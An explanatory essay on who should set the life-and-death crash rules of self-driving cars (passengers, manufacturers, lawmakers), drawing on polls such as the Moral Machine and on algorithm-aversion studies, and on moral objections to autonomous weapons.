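About two-thirds of the reasons for letting the passenger decide are about self-determination, if that includes being the person most affected as well as freedom. A claim based on owning the car is different, because it would give a robotaxi's passenger no say and might give the company that owns it a lot of say. People who distrust the technology may not be claiming a right to decide, and a better car might satisfy them.

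A passenger may also want to decide for reasons other than survival. More than a third of respondents would have had the car swerve and kill them instead of the child, and a passenger who wants to die in place of a child has as much reason to want control as one who wants to live. Open Roboethics did not report how many of these respondents also wanted the passenger to decide.

The lead of passengers over lawmakers would be uncertain even if the 113 respondents had been a random sample of the public. In numbers of people, it is about 50 against 37. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference between two answers to the same question is

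1.96 × √[(0.44 + 0.33 − 0.11²) / 113] ≈ 0.16

so an 11-point lead comes with a margin of 16 points either way. The reasons rest on smaller numbers still. Only about 14 people chose the manufacturer, so "expertise" may represent about nine of them. Nobody aged 45 or over chose lawmakers, but most respondents were probably much younger than that.

The sample was also far from random. More than four-fifths of the respondents were men, and all had found the poll on a robotics website. In the article that linked to the poll, Millar argued that drivers should decide. Respondents also had to answer as the person in the car, never as the child or the child's parent. All of this should have favoured the passenger, yet more than half did not choose the passenger to decide. The poll is good evidence that people hold each of these reasons, but not of how common each one is.

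Larger surveys, such as the Moral Machine, have mostly asked what the car should do. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) does name consumers, manufacturers and governments as the three groups that might decide, and treats whether governments should regulate these choices as a critical problem. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran three online surveys for the paper in June 2015. According to Contissa and colleagues, most people seemed to disapprove of regulation that would force cars to minimise deaths. A respondent could object to such a law because it takes the choice away from passengers, or because it might require the car to kill them. To separate these reasons, a survey would have to ask about different laws, including one that always protected the passenger.

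### Control and the feeling of control

People who say they want control over a fatal choice could mean control over the outcome of their own case when it arises, as when a patient refuses surgery, or control over the rule, as when a passenger uses a dial to set in advance what the car will do. People can also feel in control without having much influence over either, as when a pedestrian presses a button that isn't connected to the traffic lights. Self-determination requires real control, so it matters whether the feeling alone would satisfy people who object.

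Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied how much control people need before they will use an algorithm they know to be imperfect. In the first experiment, 288 participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test and earned more money for smaller errors. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

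The second experiment, with 816 participants, reduced the amount of control. Of the participants who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. That rose to 71% when they could move the forecasts by up to 5 or 10 percentiles, and 68% when they could move them by up to 2. Participants didn't use all the freedom they had. Those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by an average of 1.33.

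Being able to adjust the model's estimates by two percentiles was worth very little money. Participants earned 50 cents if their average error was within 5 percentiles, and 10 cents less for each further 5. They earned 20 cents at the model's usual error of 17.5, and would have earned the same if perfect adjustments had reduced it to 15.5. Because the model's error varied between sets of students, a small adjustment might occasionally have earned someone another 10 cents, but that hardly explains a rise from 47% to 68%.

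Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome but cared little about having more. Participants may also have overestimated how much their small corrections would help. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process. Having that control also seems to have made them more willing to let the model work alone later. In a second round, about 30% chose to do so, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust the forecasts in the first.

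Participants wanted to adjust human forecasts as well as algorithmic ones. In a further study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants forecasts made by another person. The option to adjust them raised the share who used them from 21% to 41%. For the algorithm's forecasts, the share rose by almost as much, from 46% to 69%. This fits Millar's complaint, which is about human engineers.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted demand for rental bikes. Of those who had to choose whether to use the model, 51.1% used it when they couldn't adjust its predictions and 73.9% when they could change them by up to 50 bikes. Some participants also saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, affected the prediction, but the graphs had no statistically significant effect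 on whether they chose the model. People who want a say may therefore not accept an explanation instead.

Giving people influence over how a model works has had mixed results. Cheng's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a separate study from the 2016 paper with the same main title, compared "outcome control", a say in how people use the model's predictions, with "process control", a say in how the model is built. Letting people choose the algorithm used to train the model made them less averse to it, but letting them change the inputs didn't. Having both kinds of control was no better than having one. Cheng only partly replicated the earlier result about adjusting predictions.

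A personal ethics setting is closer to process control, because the passenger chooses the rule but cannot change what the car does in the tunnel. The best-supported finding is therefore about a kind of control she would not have. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* suggests the 2016 experiment as a possible way to win acceptance for algorithms in settings such as self-driving cars and hospitals. But a forecaster who makes a bad adjustment loses only a few cents of her own money and harms nobody else.

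Small adjustments also work differently on the dial. Moving it from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses who dies in the tunnel, but moving it from 0.6 to 0.9 has no effect. A manufacturer could fit a dial that never went below 0.6, and passengers might be as content with it as the participants who could move a forecast by two percentiles. The car would hit the child on every setting, so a passenger who wanted to die in the child's place could not choose to.

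### The child in the tunnel

The child is also affected but cannot choose the car's setting. If anyone who may die because of a decision has a special claim to make it, the child has the same claim as the passenger. If both would choose to live, the principle supports two instructions that the car cannot both follow. The hospital has the same problem with its kidney, because patients A and B may both die and each could reasonably choose to have the transplant. With weapons, the person most affected is the target, and no army would accept letting the target decide.

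The conflict disappears if the passenger chooses to sacrifice herself. In altruistic mode she gives up only her own life, much like a patient who refuses resuscitation. Millar's argument is convincing here. A manufacturer that programmed every car to protect its passenger would force her to survive at a child's expense, whatever she believed she owed the child.

Egoistic mode is different because it decides whether the child lives. A passenger who chooses it is like a patient who insists on receiving the hospital's only kidney. Respect for her consent doesn't entitle her to it. Millar's comparison may show that the manufacturer lacks the authority to decide, but it doesn't show that the passenger has it.

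Many of the poll's respondents argued that the child caused the danger. That may be a reason to save the passenger, but it doesn't make her the right person to judge the child's fault, since she benefits if the child is blamed. The "risk contract" favors saving the child, because the passenger chose to travel by car and the child made no such agreement. A lawmaker could weigh both considerations without their own life being at stake.

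The defence of necessity may excuse someone from punishment for saving herself, but it doesn't give her a right to choose who dies. The excuse is also easier to accept for a driver with half a second to react than for a passenger who set her dial at home. Contissa and colleagues themselves question whether it would still apply if the passenger had valued her life at 99 times a stranger's and the car killed somebody to spare her a 2% risk.

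The passenger would sometimes also be deciding for other people in the car. Contissa and colleagues give an example with four passengers and two people in the road, in which the car multiplies each side's expected loss by the number of people on it. One setting covers all four passengers, so a driver who chooses altruistic mode also accepts the risk of being sacrificed on behalf of her friend in the front seat and the toddler in the back.

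A narrower version of the proposal would let the dial turn only from altruistic to impartial, so that *x* could never exceed 0.5. Passengers could then give their own lives less weight than a stranger's but never more. This would also avoid a danger that *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) describes, that society ends up worse off if everyone picks the selfish setting. But if the passenger in the tunnel left the dial at exactly 0.5, the result would be a tie and the car would follow its default. If the manufacturer had written that default, the manufacturer would still be deciding whether she or the child died.

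Another way is to give everyone affected a say before anyone knows who will be in the car and who will be in the road. The respondents who chose lawmakers for their democratic legitimacy wanted something like this. The child is too young to vote, but her parents can, and a legislature can hear from people who never travel by car. The passenger would then have one vote among millions on a decision that may kill her, which is much less say than Millar wanted her to have.

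## The objection to setting one rule for everyone

A passenger might be willing to hit a wall to save a child and still object to programming every car to do the same. These views are consistent because she would be giving up only her own life, while a rule for every car would also kill passengers who wanted to live, no matter how large a majority voted for it.

Someone who objects to setting one rule for everyone may think that a programmer has no authority over strangers' lives, or that writing a rule is premeditated in a way that a driver's swerve is not. She may object to every car following the same rule because the same kind of person would lose every time. Or she may think people and cultures disagree too much about the right choice for anyone to set one rule. A rule that avoids one of these objections can still be open to another.

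### The programmer's authority

Millar argues that an engineer who programs cars to swerve is deciding for far more people than a driver who swerves to avoid a crash. The driver's choice affects the few people around her, but the engineer's affects everyone who will ever ride in one of the cars or walk in front of one, and none of them appointed the engineer. Few researchers have asked engineers whether they agree.

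Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024) interviewed 24 experts in Switzerland for *Bearing the weight*, which they describe as the first investigation of what developers think about programming cars for collisions. Nine of the experts had programmed the cars' decision-making or developed another part of the cars. Most of the rest worked on automation or traffic systems, and a few led companies or regulatory bodies.

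The interviewers asked the experts about their own moral outlook and whether it would be a suitable guide for programming a car's behaviour in a collision. Eight said no, four were unsure and two said yes. (The paper gives no answer for the other ten.) One of those who said no said they were "just one person", and another expected to be biased. A programmer of self-driving cars said they would refuse to program a car for a trolley-like case unless someone gave them clear guidelines.

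The experts were open to common rules. Seventeen wanted an ethical framework from outside, and 14 thought a wide range of people should help write it. One remarked that countries don't ask engineers to write their ethical rules. This may partly reflect a wish to avoid blame, as well as modesty about their authority. One expert said a scientist whose algorithm killed people would not feel good, and that programmers would be happy to comply with a guideline.

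The same research group also interviewed 22 experts from outside Switzerland. *‘That’s just weird’* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025) covers all 46 experts. Sixteen pointed out that a car's fatal decisions really come from somewhere else, such as its designers or its training data. Some of them asked whose morals the car would follow. One expert opposed letting cars kill anyone in a dilemma as long as nobody could answer that question.

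This evidence is thin because it comes from one set of interviews, mostly with people in Europe and the United States, and the interviewers did not put every question to every expert in the same form. Evidence on students is thinner still, because experiments that recruit them tend to give them a different role. For the first of two studies in *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) recruited participants mostly from the local university. The 85 whose answers they used saw two obstacles ahead of a car and chose which to spare. Across both studies, participants saved children in about 90% of cases and elderly people in about 10%. But they were choosing as the driver, and nobody asked them to program that choice into other people's cars. Sütfeld and colleagues also did not analyse what their participants studied, so we can't tell from the results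 whether engineering students would answer differently from medical students.

### Deciding at a desk

Suppose two drivers each swerve and kill a pedestrian. One panicked, while the other followed a decision she had made months earlier to swerve into a pedestrian if she ever had to choose. The outcome is the same, but most people would probably judge the second driver more harshly. A programmer who writes a crash rule is more like the second driver, and his own life was never in danger.

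The philosopher Patrick Lin makes this point in an article summarised in Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014). Human drivers usually react by instinct, whereas the designers of a self-driving car would decide the outcome of its crashes in advance. Lin thinks an instruction to hit one kind of object rather than another looks like a targeting algorithm.

Some of the experts in the Milford interviews felt the same unease. One said that a programmed choice has "intent behind it", so the death is not simply an accident. Another thought that cars should meet a higher standard than drivers because more forethought goes into their choices. Others saw forethought as the machine's great advantage. One called the human reaction a reflex rather than a real decision, and trusted a future car to choose better. The expert who spoke of intent also thought that writing the choice in code would force society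 to state its principles.

*Humans, machines, and double standards?* reports that people generally find a human driver's actions in such accidents more permissible than a self-driving car's. One explanation it offers is that people make allowances for split-second decisions. Another is that they dislike machines making life-and-death decisions, regardless of timing. To tell these apart, researchers could ask people to judge a driver who had decided what to do long before the crash. If people object to premeditation, they should rate her actions about as permissible as the car's.

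The reluctance also has limits. In *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, most participants wanted the car to keep straight when one life was at stake either way, and more wanted this when a program was deciding. When ten pedestrians had run into the road, the vast majority wanted the car to swerve, whether or not a program was deciding.

Premeditation can't be wrong in itself, because all safety engineering is premeditated. One of the Swiss experts compared programming a car to designing anti-lock brakes. The brake engineer also makes decisions in advance, knowing that some people will die in cars with his brakes, but he doesn't select a group, such as motorcyclists, to be the victims. The objection to premeditation is strongest against a rule that selects victims by the group they belong to, and very weak against one that lowers the risk for everybody.

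### The same loser every time

When drivers face the same emergency, some go left and others go right. One of Milford's experts pointed out that self-driving cars would all do the same thing, and thought this would be a loss. Milford and colleagues say academic writers very rarely share this dislike of uniformity, since they tend to treat consistency as desirable.

An invented example shows what changes when one rule applies to everyone. In each of 1,000 crashes, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Riders die in 30% of collisions if they are wearing a helmet and in 60% if they are not.

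| Rule in every car | Deaths with a helmet | Deaths without a helmet | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hit the rider with a helmet | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Always hit the rider without one | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Choose at random | 150 | 300 | 450 |

If panicking drivers swerved left as often as right, they would produce the result in the bottom row without anyone choosing it. The top row saves 150 more lives, but everyone who dies had taken the precaution of wearing a helmet. Lin points out that such a rule might discourage people from wearing helmets, so the saving may not last. If every rider stopped wearing one, 600 would die whichever rider the car hit.

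The Open Roboethics initiative asked Robohub's readers about a similar choice in July 2014, and hardly anyone wanted the car to base its decision on the helmet.

| What should the car do? | Two motorcyclists | An SUV and a compact car |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the better-protected one | 2% | 20% |
| Hit the less-protected one | 10% | 3% |
| Brake and do nothing else | 45% | 37% |
| Not be able to detect the difference | 30% | 25% |
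| Decide with a random number | 3% | not reported |

The last three answers in the motorcycle column add up to 78% who wanted the car to ignore the helmet. More readers were willing to hit the SUV, and the pollsters suggest this is because the driver of a compact car is doing nothing wrong, while a rider without a helmet often is. But 70% of respondents said a car should not always hit the person breaking traffic laws, and 20% said it should.

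The same poll found 52% in favour of minimising overall harm as a general rule, but only 2% would hit the better-protected rider, which is what minimising harm requires here. People may like the principle until they see whom it would harm. The wording may also be responsible, because the option was to minimise harm "by spreading out harms", and a rule that always hits helmeted riders concentrates harm on them. Robohub did not say how many people replied, and its readers, as in the tunnel poll, were not a random sample, so the percentages are rough at best.

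A car that ignores helmets may not satisfy the law. Lin notes that a manufacturer could be liable if its car had information that would have saved a life and didn't use it. He concludes that cars may have to avoid collecting that information.

### How much people disagree

Over two million people had taken part in the Moral Machine by the time its results appeared in October 2018, according to Dizikes (2018), in *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?*. In one scenario that PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* (2018) describes, three pedestrians leap in front of a car with three people in it, and the car can hit either them or a concrete barrier. The scenarios changed several features at once, so the researchers used conjoint analysis, as Longoni and colleagues did with healthcare providers. For age, the calculation is

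effect of age = probability of sparing the young − probability of sparing the old

with everything else about the scenarios averaged out. If users spared the young in 70% of cases and the old in 30%, the effect would be 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

According to KQED's *Should Self-Driving Cars Have Ethics?*, respondents everywhere tended to spare humans over animals, the many over the few, and the young over the old. The researchers sorted the 130 countries with more than 100 respondents into three clusters, which differed in how strongly people held these preferences. The preference for the young was especially strong in the "Southern" cluster, which includes Latin America, France, Hungary and the Czech Republic.

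A common rule is easier to set when countries differ in how strongly they hold a preference than when they hold opposite preferences. If most people in two countries would save the child, the same rule suits both majorities, even if one is smaller. National averages hide the minority in each country whom the rule doesn't suit. The averages also come from people who chose to visit a website, and they may not resemble their compatriots.

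Experts also disagree with each other. *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) gave the 46 experts two cases. In one, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, it must either hit a fallen boulder, which kills its occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers asked the experts what they would want to know before programming the car's response, then changed the details to see whether the experts would change their minds.

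Seventeen experts cited the number of lives at stake. Ten thought it most important that the car obey the rules of the road, and ten considered who was responsible for the danger. Five cared about the victims' character, and three insisted on protecting the occupant regardless of the numbers. Some gave more than one of these reasons. Thirteen kept to their answers in both cases, eight changed their minds in both, and 11 wavered without settling on a new answer. Six avoided the question, one of them by saying that there was no correct answer and that the car should toss a coin. If each of these people had programmed a car, the make of the car would have determined who died on the mountain road.

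### Refusing to rank the victims

Moral Machine users could only choose which group died, and had no way to say that a feature should be ignored. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this made people look keener on ranking lives than they are.

A simplified version of the Moral Machine experiment surveyed 2,352 people from the United States and Britain, chosen to resemble each country's population. About half had to pick a group to save, and their answers closely matched the original results. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to pick, 87.7% would save women over men, but 97.9% of those with the third option wanted the car to treat men and women equally.

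The Moral Machine team (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) replied in the same issue of *Nature*, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, that two of the three options contained the word "kill" and the third, equal treatment, did not. Equal treatment could be described just as accurately as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, and fewer respondents would like that description. Bigman and Gray had already tried a blunter wording in a second study of 843 Americans, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, the share choosing equality fell by between 16 and 27 percentage points. The new wording may not account for the whole drop, since the second study also used a less representative sample.

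Awad and colleagues added that Moral Machine users could have expressed indifference to age by ignoring it in their choices. If millions had done so, age would have come out at the bottom of the list. But a large effect of age is compatible with most people ignoring it. Suppose that 40% of users always save the younger group, while 60% pay no attention to age and so save the younger group half the time. The young survive in

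0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70

of cases and the old in 0.30, which gives the effect of 0.40 from the earlier example. The calculation can show that some people rank lives by age without showing that most do.

The team had better evidence in unpublished data. After making 13 choices, users could adjust a slider for each feature. Each slider ran from favoring one group to favoring the other, with equal treatment in the middle. Data from 585,531 users lean the same way as Bigman and Gray's results on some features and the opposite way on age.

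| Feature | Moral Machine choices | Most common slider setting | Bigman and Gray, with equality allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Weak preference for women | Equal | 97.9% equal (first study), 92.6% (second) |
| Social status | Preference for high status | Equal | 84.7% equal (second study) |
| Age | Strong preference for the young | Favours the young | About 80% equal (first study) |
| Number of people | Strong preference for more | Favours more | Equality not the most common answer |

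Each slider started at an estimate of the user's own preference, based on the choices they had just made, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. The pattern was the same among users who moved the relevant slider, but they may still have stopped short of where they would have put it unprompted. So there is strong evidence that people refuse to rank lives by gender or status, but it is still unsettled whether the same is true of age.

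People were more willing to let a car consider the number of lives at stake than other features. In Bigman and Gray's first study, equal treatment was the most common answer for every feature except the number of people. In a third study, they asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. Both cars considered features of the situation, such as how many people would die, but one also considered age, gender and status. The car that did not consider those traits was chosen by 89.9% of respondents. Because both cars counted lives, respondents had no way to reject counting.

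A third option doesn't always attract a majority, either. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a November 2021 survey in which 406 people could decline to say what the car should do. They declined in 18.9% of cases, and in 62.5% they wanted the car to swerve, sparing pedestrians but putting its passengers at risk. Answering "no preference" sounds like not caring, so it isn't equivalent to answering "treat them equally," which states a principle that people can be proud of.

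### Leaving the choice to chance

A random draw can settle which way a car steers when the principle of equal treatment doesn't. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) tested whether people would choose a draw even when it was likely to do more harm.

In their first experiment, students at a German university did a tedious task and earned an average of €8.70. A decider then had to cancel either one person's earnings or two other people's, or let a computer pick between these outcomes with equal probability. When the loss was only hypothetical, 34.6% of 52 deciders chose the draw. When it was real, 46% of 50 did. Bodenschatz and colleagues conclude that chance appeals more when the consequences are real, but the samples are too small for that. The difference is 11 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is

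1.96 × √[(0.346 × 0.654) / 52 + (0.46 × 0.54) / 50] ≈ 0.19

or 19 points either way.

Deciders might have used the draw to avoid an unpleasant choice. To find out, the researchers had 72 other students rate how moral each decision was. Half gave the highest rating to someone who used the draw, and 45.8% gave it to someone who cancelled one person's earnings. That suggests many people think using the draw is right, though it doesn't prove the deciders chose it for that reason.

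A sample of Americans then considered two cases in which someone had to die. In the first, an empty self-driving car had to kill either one pedestrian on one pavement or two on the other. Of 389 people, 67.6% wanted it to kill the one and 30.6% wanted a random draw to decide. In the second, an algorithm could send a specialist to only one of two COVID-19 patients, and the other would die. One patient was 50 years old with a 75% chance of survival, and the other was 59 with an 85% chance. Of 372 people, 51.1% chose the random draw.

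The draw costs much less in the hospital. With the pedestrians, it raises the expected number of deaths from 1 to

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5

With the patients, it lowers the expected number of survivors from 0.85 to

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.80

Giving everyone an equal chance saves, on average, half a life less in the first case and a twentieth of a life less in the second. Bodenschatz and colleagues explain the results slightly differently: people who want the best outcome could not agree on which outcome was best in the hospital, since one patient was younger and the other was more likely to live. Under either explanation, a sizeable minority would choose equal chances even in the first case, where the loss is larger, because the lone pedestrian would then have a 50% chance of living instead of none.

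Bodenschatz and colleagues mention that some hospitals in Pennsylvania used lotteries to allocate remdesivir, an emergency treatment for COVID-19. Patients who didn't get the drug reportedly still supported the system, although this evidence is anecdotal.

### Germany's rule against personal features

In 2017, a 14-member commission advised Germany's transport ministry on the ethics of self-driving cars, and Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports that the ministry adopted its recommendations. The ninth guideline bars cars from choosing between victims by personal features such as age or gender. It would also rule out weighing character, as five experts in the Milford interviews wanted to do. One of them asked how valuable each person was to society.

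Readers disagree about whether the commission allowed cars to consider how many lives are at stake. According to Sütfeld and colleagues, it left the question open. *All things equal* interprets the guidelines as rejecting the sacrifice of innocent people to save others, but adds that some scholars think they still allow calculations of risk. These readings are compatible if designers may reduce the number of people in danger generally, but may not program a car to hit a bystander to save a larger group.

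Milford and colleagues write that the guidelines became the basis for an amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act. Under the amended Act, if a driverless car can't avoid endangering somebody's life, its accident-avoidance system must not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

A German car in the tunnel therefore may not use the child's age as a reason to spare the child. But the ban doesn't require the car to spare the passenger either. The guidelines would assign more risk to people who bring danger into traffic, such as pedestrians who cross on a red light. Some of the experts thought that this includes anyone who travels by car, but the child who trips in the road has arguably brought danger too. Germany's common rule limits the reasons a car may use, but the country still needs another rule to decide who dies in the tunnel.

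### Doing nothing is also a rule

Most of the alternatives that people prefer to a common rule are also common rules. Somebody has to program a car to always brake and stay in its lane, and that instruction decides in advance, for strangers, that the car will hit the child in every such tunnel and the passengers will live. People may not see this as a choice about who dies, and they seem to approve of it more when a machine does it. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* recounts a study by Meder and colleagues, which analysed answers from 872 people, in which participants judged staying in lane more moral for a self-driving car than for a human driver.

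A lottery doesn't avoid this. With one pedestrian on the left and two on the right, the designer could give each side an equal chance, or could give the pair a two-thirds chance of surviving because there are two of them. The expected number of deaths is 1.5 under the first lottery and

(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 2 ≈ 1.33

under the second. Someone must choose between these lotteries, and every car will then run the same one. Even leaving out the sensor that detects helmets is a decision about motorcyclists that one company makes for all of them.

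Kidney allocation shows that a country can accept a common rule for life-and-death decisions. Without one, a patient's life would depend on which surgeon was on duty. Some people want a uniform rule to avoid this, including the 27% in the tunnel poll who gave uniformity as their reason for letting lawmakers decide.

Anyone who wants cars without drivers has to accept common rules, but can still make demands of those rules, including about who writes them. The American transplant network is a public body with the task of writing its policy, whereas a programmer who settles the tunnel problem on his own has only his employer's permission. Most of the experts Milford interviewed in Switzerland wanted someone else to make that decision. A legislature has a better claim to make it, though legal backing doesn't guarantee consent. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) notes that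 people in surveys have disapproved of laws ordering self-sacrifice.

The objection that the same people would lose every time also remains, and the German ban addresses only part of it. A rule that ignores age and gender can still sacrifice pedestrians to save passengers in every tunnel. Only choosing at random would prevent that, and most of the Americans in the car experiment didn't want a random choice when it was likely to kill more people. Disagreement between countries is easier to accommodate because each could set its own rule, but a car might then change whom it would hit as it crossed a border.

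The comparison with kidneys fails in one respect. Patients A and B are both already ill, and the rule decides which of them is saved. In the boulder case, the pedestrian on the pavement was in no danger until the car turned towards her. Someone can fully accept the transplant list and still believe that no rule, whoever wrote it, may send a car onto the pavement to kill her. Braking in lane avoids this objection when the bystander is on the pavement, but it doesn't help the child in the tunnel, who is already in the lane.

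## The objection that no machine should take such a decision, however well it does

Some people object to a machine making the choice at all, even if it chooses exactly as a careful human would have. This differs from the objection that no rule may send a car onto the pavement, which is about what happens to the pedestrian.

Weapons are the clearest case of this objection. Two drones each fire a missile at an enemy commander, and each kills only its target. A pilot chose the first drone's target, and software chose the second's. Anyone who objects only to the second strike can't be worried about mistakes, because neither drone made one. Better sensors would not remove this principled opposition, though they might well remove opposition that depends on outcomes.

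The main arguments for principled opposition come from the debate on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input after launch. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion*, give the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that detects enemy radars and dives into them. Once it finds a radar that fits its settings, the people who launched it can't call it off.

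### Killed by something that cannot grasp a death

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, and Christof Heyns, who reported to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings, both objected that a machine will never understand the value of a human life or what it means to take one. On this view, killing a person can be justified only if whoever does it can see him as a person and hold back. A soldier aiming at an enemy may see him weeping and decide not to shoot, although the laws of war would allow it. Software compares sensor readings with a pattern and fires if they match. The man can't appeal to it for mercy, so it treats him as an object even when he is a lawful target.

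Frank Sauer, whom Rosendorf and colleagues quote, says that "a machine taking a human life has no conception of what its action means". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, warned in 2024 that remote weapons reduce their targets "to data points", according to Perry World House's *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*.

Critics reply that a targeted commander dies either way, and that his dignity is not the only thing at stake. If human pilots killed twelve bystanders in a hundred strikes and software killed six, insisting on pilots would mean six more deaths. Someone who believes in the dignity argument can still insist on pilots, just as people can reject torture even when it might save lives. But they have to explain why the commander's dignity matters more than the lives of six people who had no part in the fighting.

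Critics also point out that human soldiers often fall short of the standard. A gunner who fires at a map reference may never think about who is there, and neither his shell nor a drone understands death. Defenders of the objection usually reply that the gunner could have thought about it. That weakens their argument, because it now depends on an ability he may never use, and it is hard to see how that ability helps the people he fires at.

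If it is enough for a human to understand what is at stake at some point, the person who launches a Harpy may satisfy the requirement too, because she knows that it will destroy a radar and may kill the crew. Anyone who makes this argument therefore needs to say how close a human decision must be to each death. Many opponents of these weapons ask for "meaningful human control", which, as Jungherr and colleagues explain it, means that a person can understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in and answer for the outcome. An officer who approves 80 targets in an hour has 45 seconds for each, and may have no more real control than the person who launched the Harpy.

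The argument is harder to apply to self-driving cars and kidney transplants, because neither is meant to kill anyone, while a weapon is meant to kill the person it selects. Someone could reject autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity and still accept a program that ranks patients for transplants.

### Someone must answer for the death

The other main principled objection concerns responsibility. An autonomous drone might kill a farmer because it mistakes the pipe he is carrying for a rocket launcher, even though the programmer tested the software properly and the commander followed the rules for using the drone and never chose the farmer as a target. It would be unfair to punish either of them for an error they could neither foresee nor control, and the drone cannot deserve punishment. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies should therefore not use such weapons, because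 fighting a war justly requires that somebody can be responsible for the deaths.

Marcus Schulzke replies that people within an army already share responsibility. Senior officers and politicians limit what soldiers may do, and they answer for failing to prevent harm. The same could apply to machines. A commander who sent an autonomous drone over a crowded market would be to blame for the deaths there, even though he had not picked out any of the victims.

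This doesn't cover the farmer, since everyone involved took proper care. But a human pilot who made the same reasonable mistake would not be guilty of a crime either. With a human pilot, though, the farmer's family would have a person who decided to kill him, could tell them why and would have to live with it. If the argument requires such a person, no law can provide one for the drone. But if someone only has to pay compensation and appear in court, a legislature could make the commander or the state liable for every wrongful death, however careful they had been.

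Rosendorf and colleagues say that worries about responsibility depend on circumstances if people see them as a matter of strict liability, but not if people see them as a matter of justice. A drone with perfect aim would not satisfy an opponent who cares about liability, but a change in the law could.

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, has also objected on more practical grounds that complex systems behave unpredictably, which makes it difficult to ensure that they comply with the laws of war. This objection would weaken if the systems became predictable. A person can hold both this objection and a principled one, and a poll that records only "opposed" doesn't show which of them a respondent holds.

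### Moral objections that depend on results

People who call autonomous weapons immoral may not oppose them on principle, because a moral conviction can be about results. Skitka (2021) defines moral convictions as attitudes that people see as grounded in a fundamental distinction between right and wrong. People tend to regard these attitudes as universally true, and authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on them. A woman may be certain that killing civilians is wrong and oppose autonomous weapons only because she expects them to kill more civilians. Good evidence that they killed fewer could change her mind about the weapons while leaving her conviction unchanged.

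In *Morally opposed*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) therefore distinguish attitudes by whether someone holds them with moral conviction and whether they concern the weapon's inherent characteristics or its outcomes. An earlier version of the paper (2020) named four types of reaction, which seem to fit the combinations as follows. The example reasons are invented.

| | Concerned with the weapon itself | Concerned with outcomes |
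|---|---|---|
| **Moral conviction** | Moral instinct: "A machine must never decide to kill" | Moral outcome: "It will kill more civilians" |
| **No moral conviction** | Technology sceptic: "I don't like relying on software" | Operational outcome: "It won't win battles" |

Opposition is fully principled only if it does not depend on outcomes. Using two waves of a large American election survey, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common but that opponents of autonomous weapons had different kinds of reasons. Some people's attitudes did depend on outcomes, above all on whether the weapons protected civilians.

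### The reasons opponents give

Campaigners for a ban have a legal reason to care about polls, because the Martens clause, a passage in the laws of war, appeals to the "public conscience" in cases that the treaties don't cover. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that many people found the idea of machines deciding to kill shocking, but its evidence was anecdotal.

In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons through YouGov. She reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter* that 55% opposed the weapons, 26% were in favour and 18% were unsure. Nearly 40% of all respondents were strongly opposed. Opposition was higher among military personnel, veterans and their families, and highest among troops on active duty. This makes it harder to attribute the objection to ignorance of war, although troops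 might also be worried about their jobs.

Carpenter concluded that people mainly felt that some acts belong in human hands, which she called "human nationalism". Her own count, which was preliminary and covered about half of the answers, only partly supports this. The most common reason among opponents was that machines can't match humans' judgement of a situation, an objection that a better machine might overcome. Others mentioned accountability, empathy and error, or simply called the idea terrifying. One former soldier gave a mix of reasons, saying that a machine has no remorse but also that a human could notice that supposed fighters were really children.

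Campaigners' language might have inflated the opposition. *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous* (2015) warns that emotional wording and descriptions that make robots sound human can bias answers. Carpenter had asked half her sample about "lethal robots" and the other half about weapons described in dry military terms, and found almost no difference between their answers. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so she could have missed a small effect.

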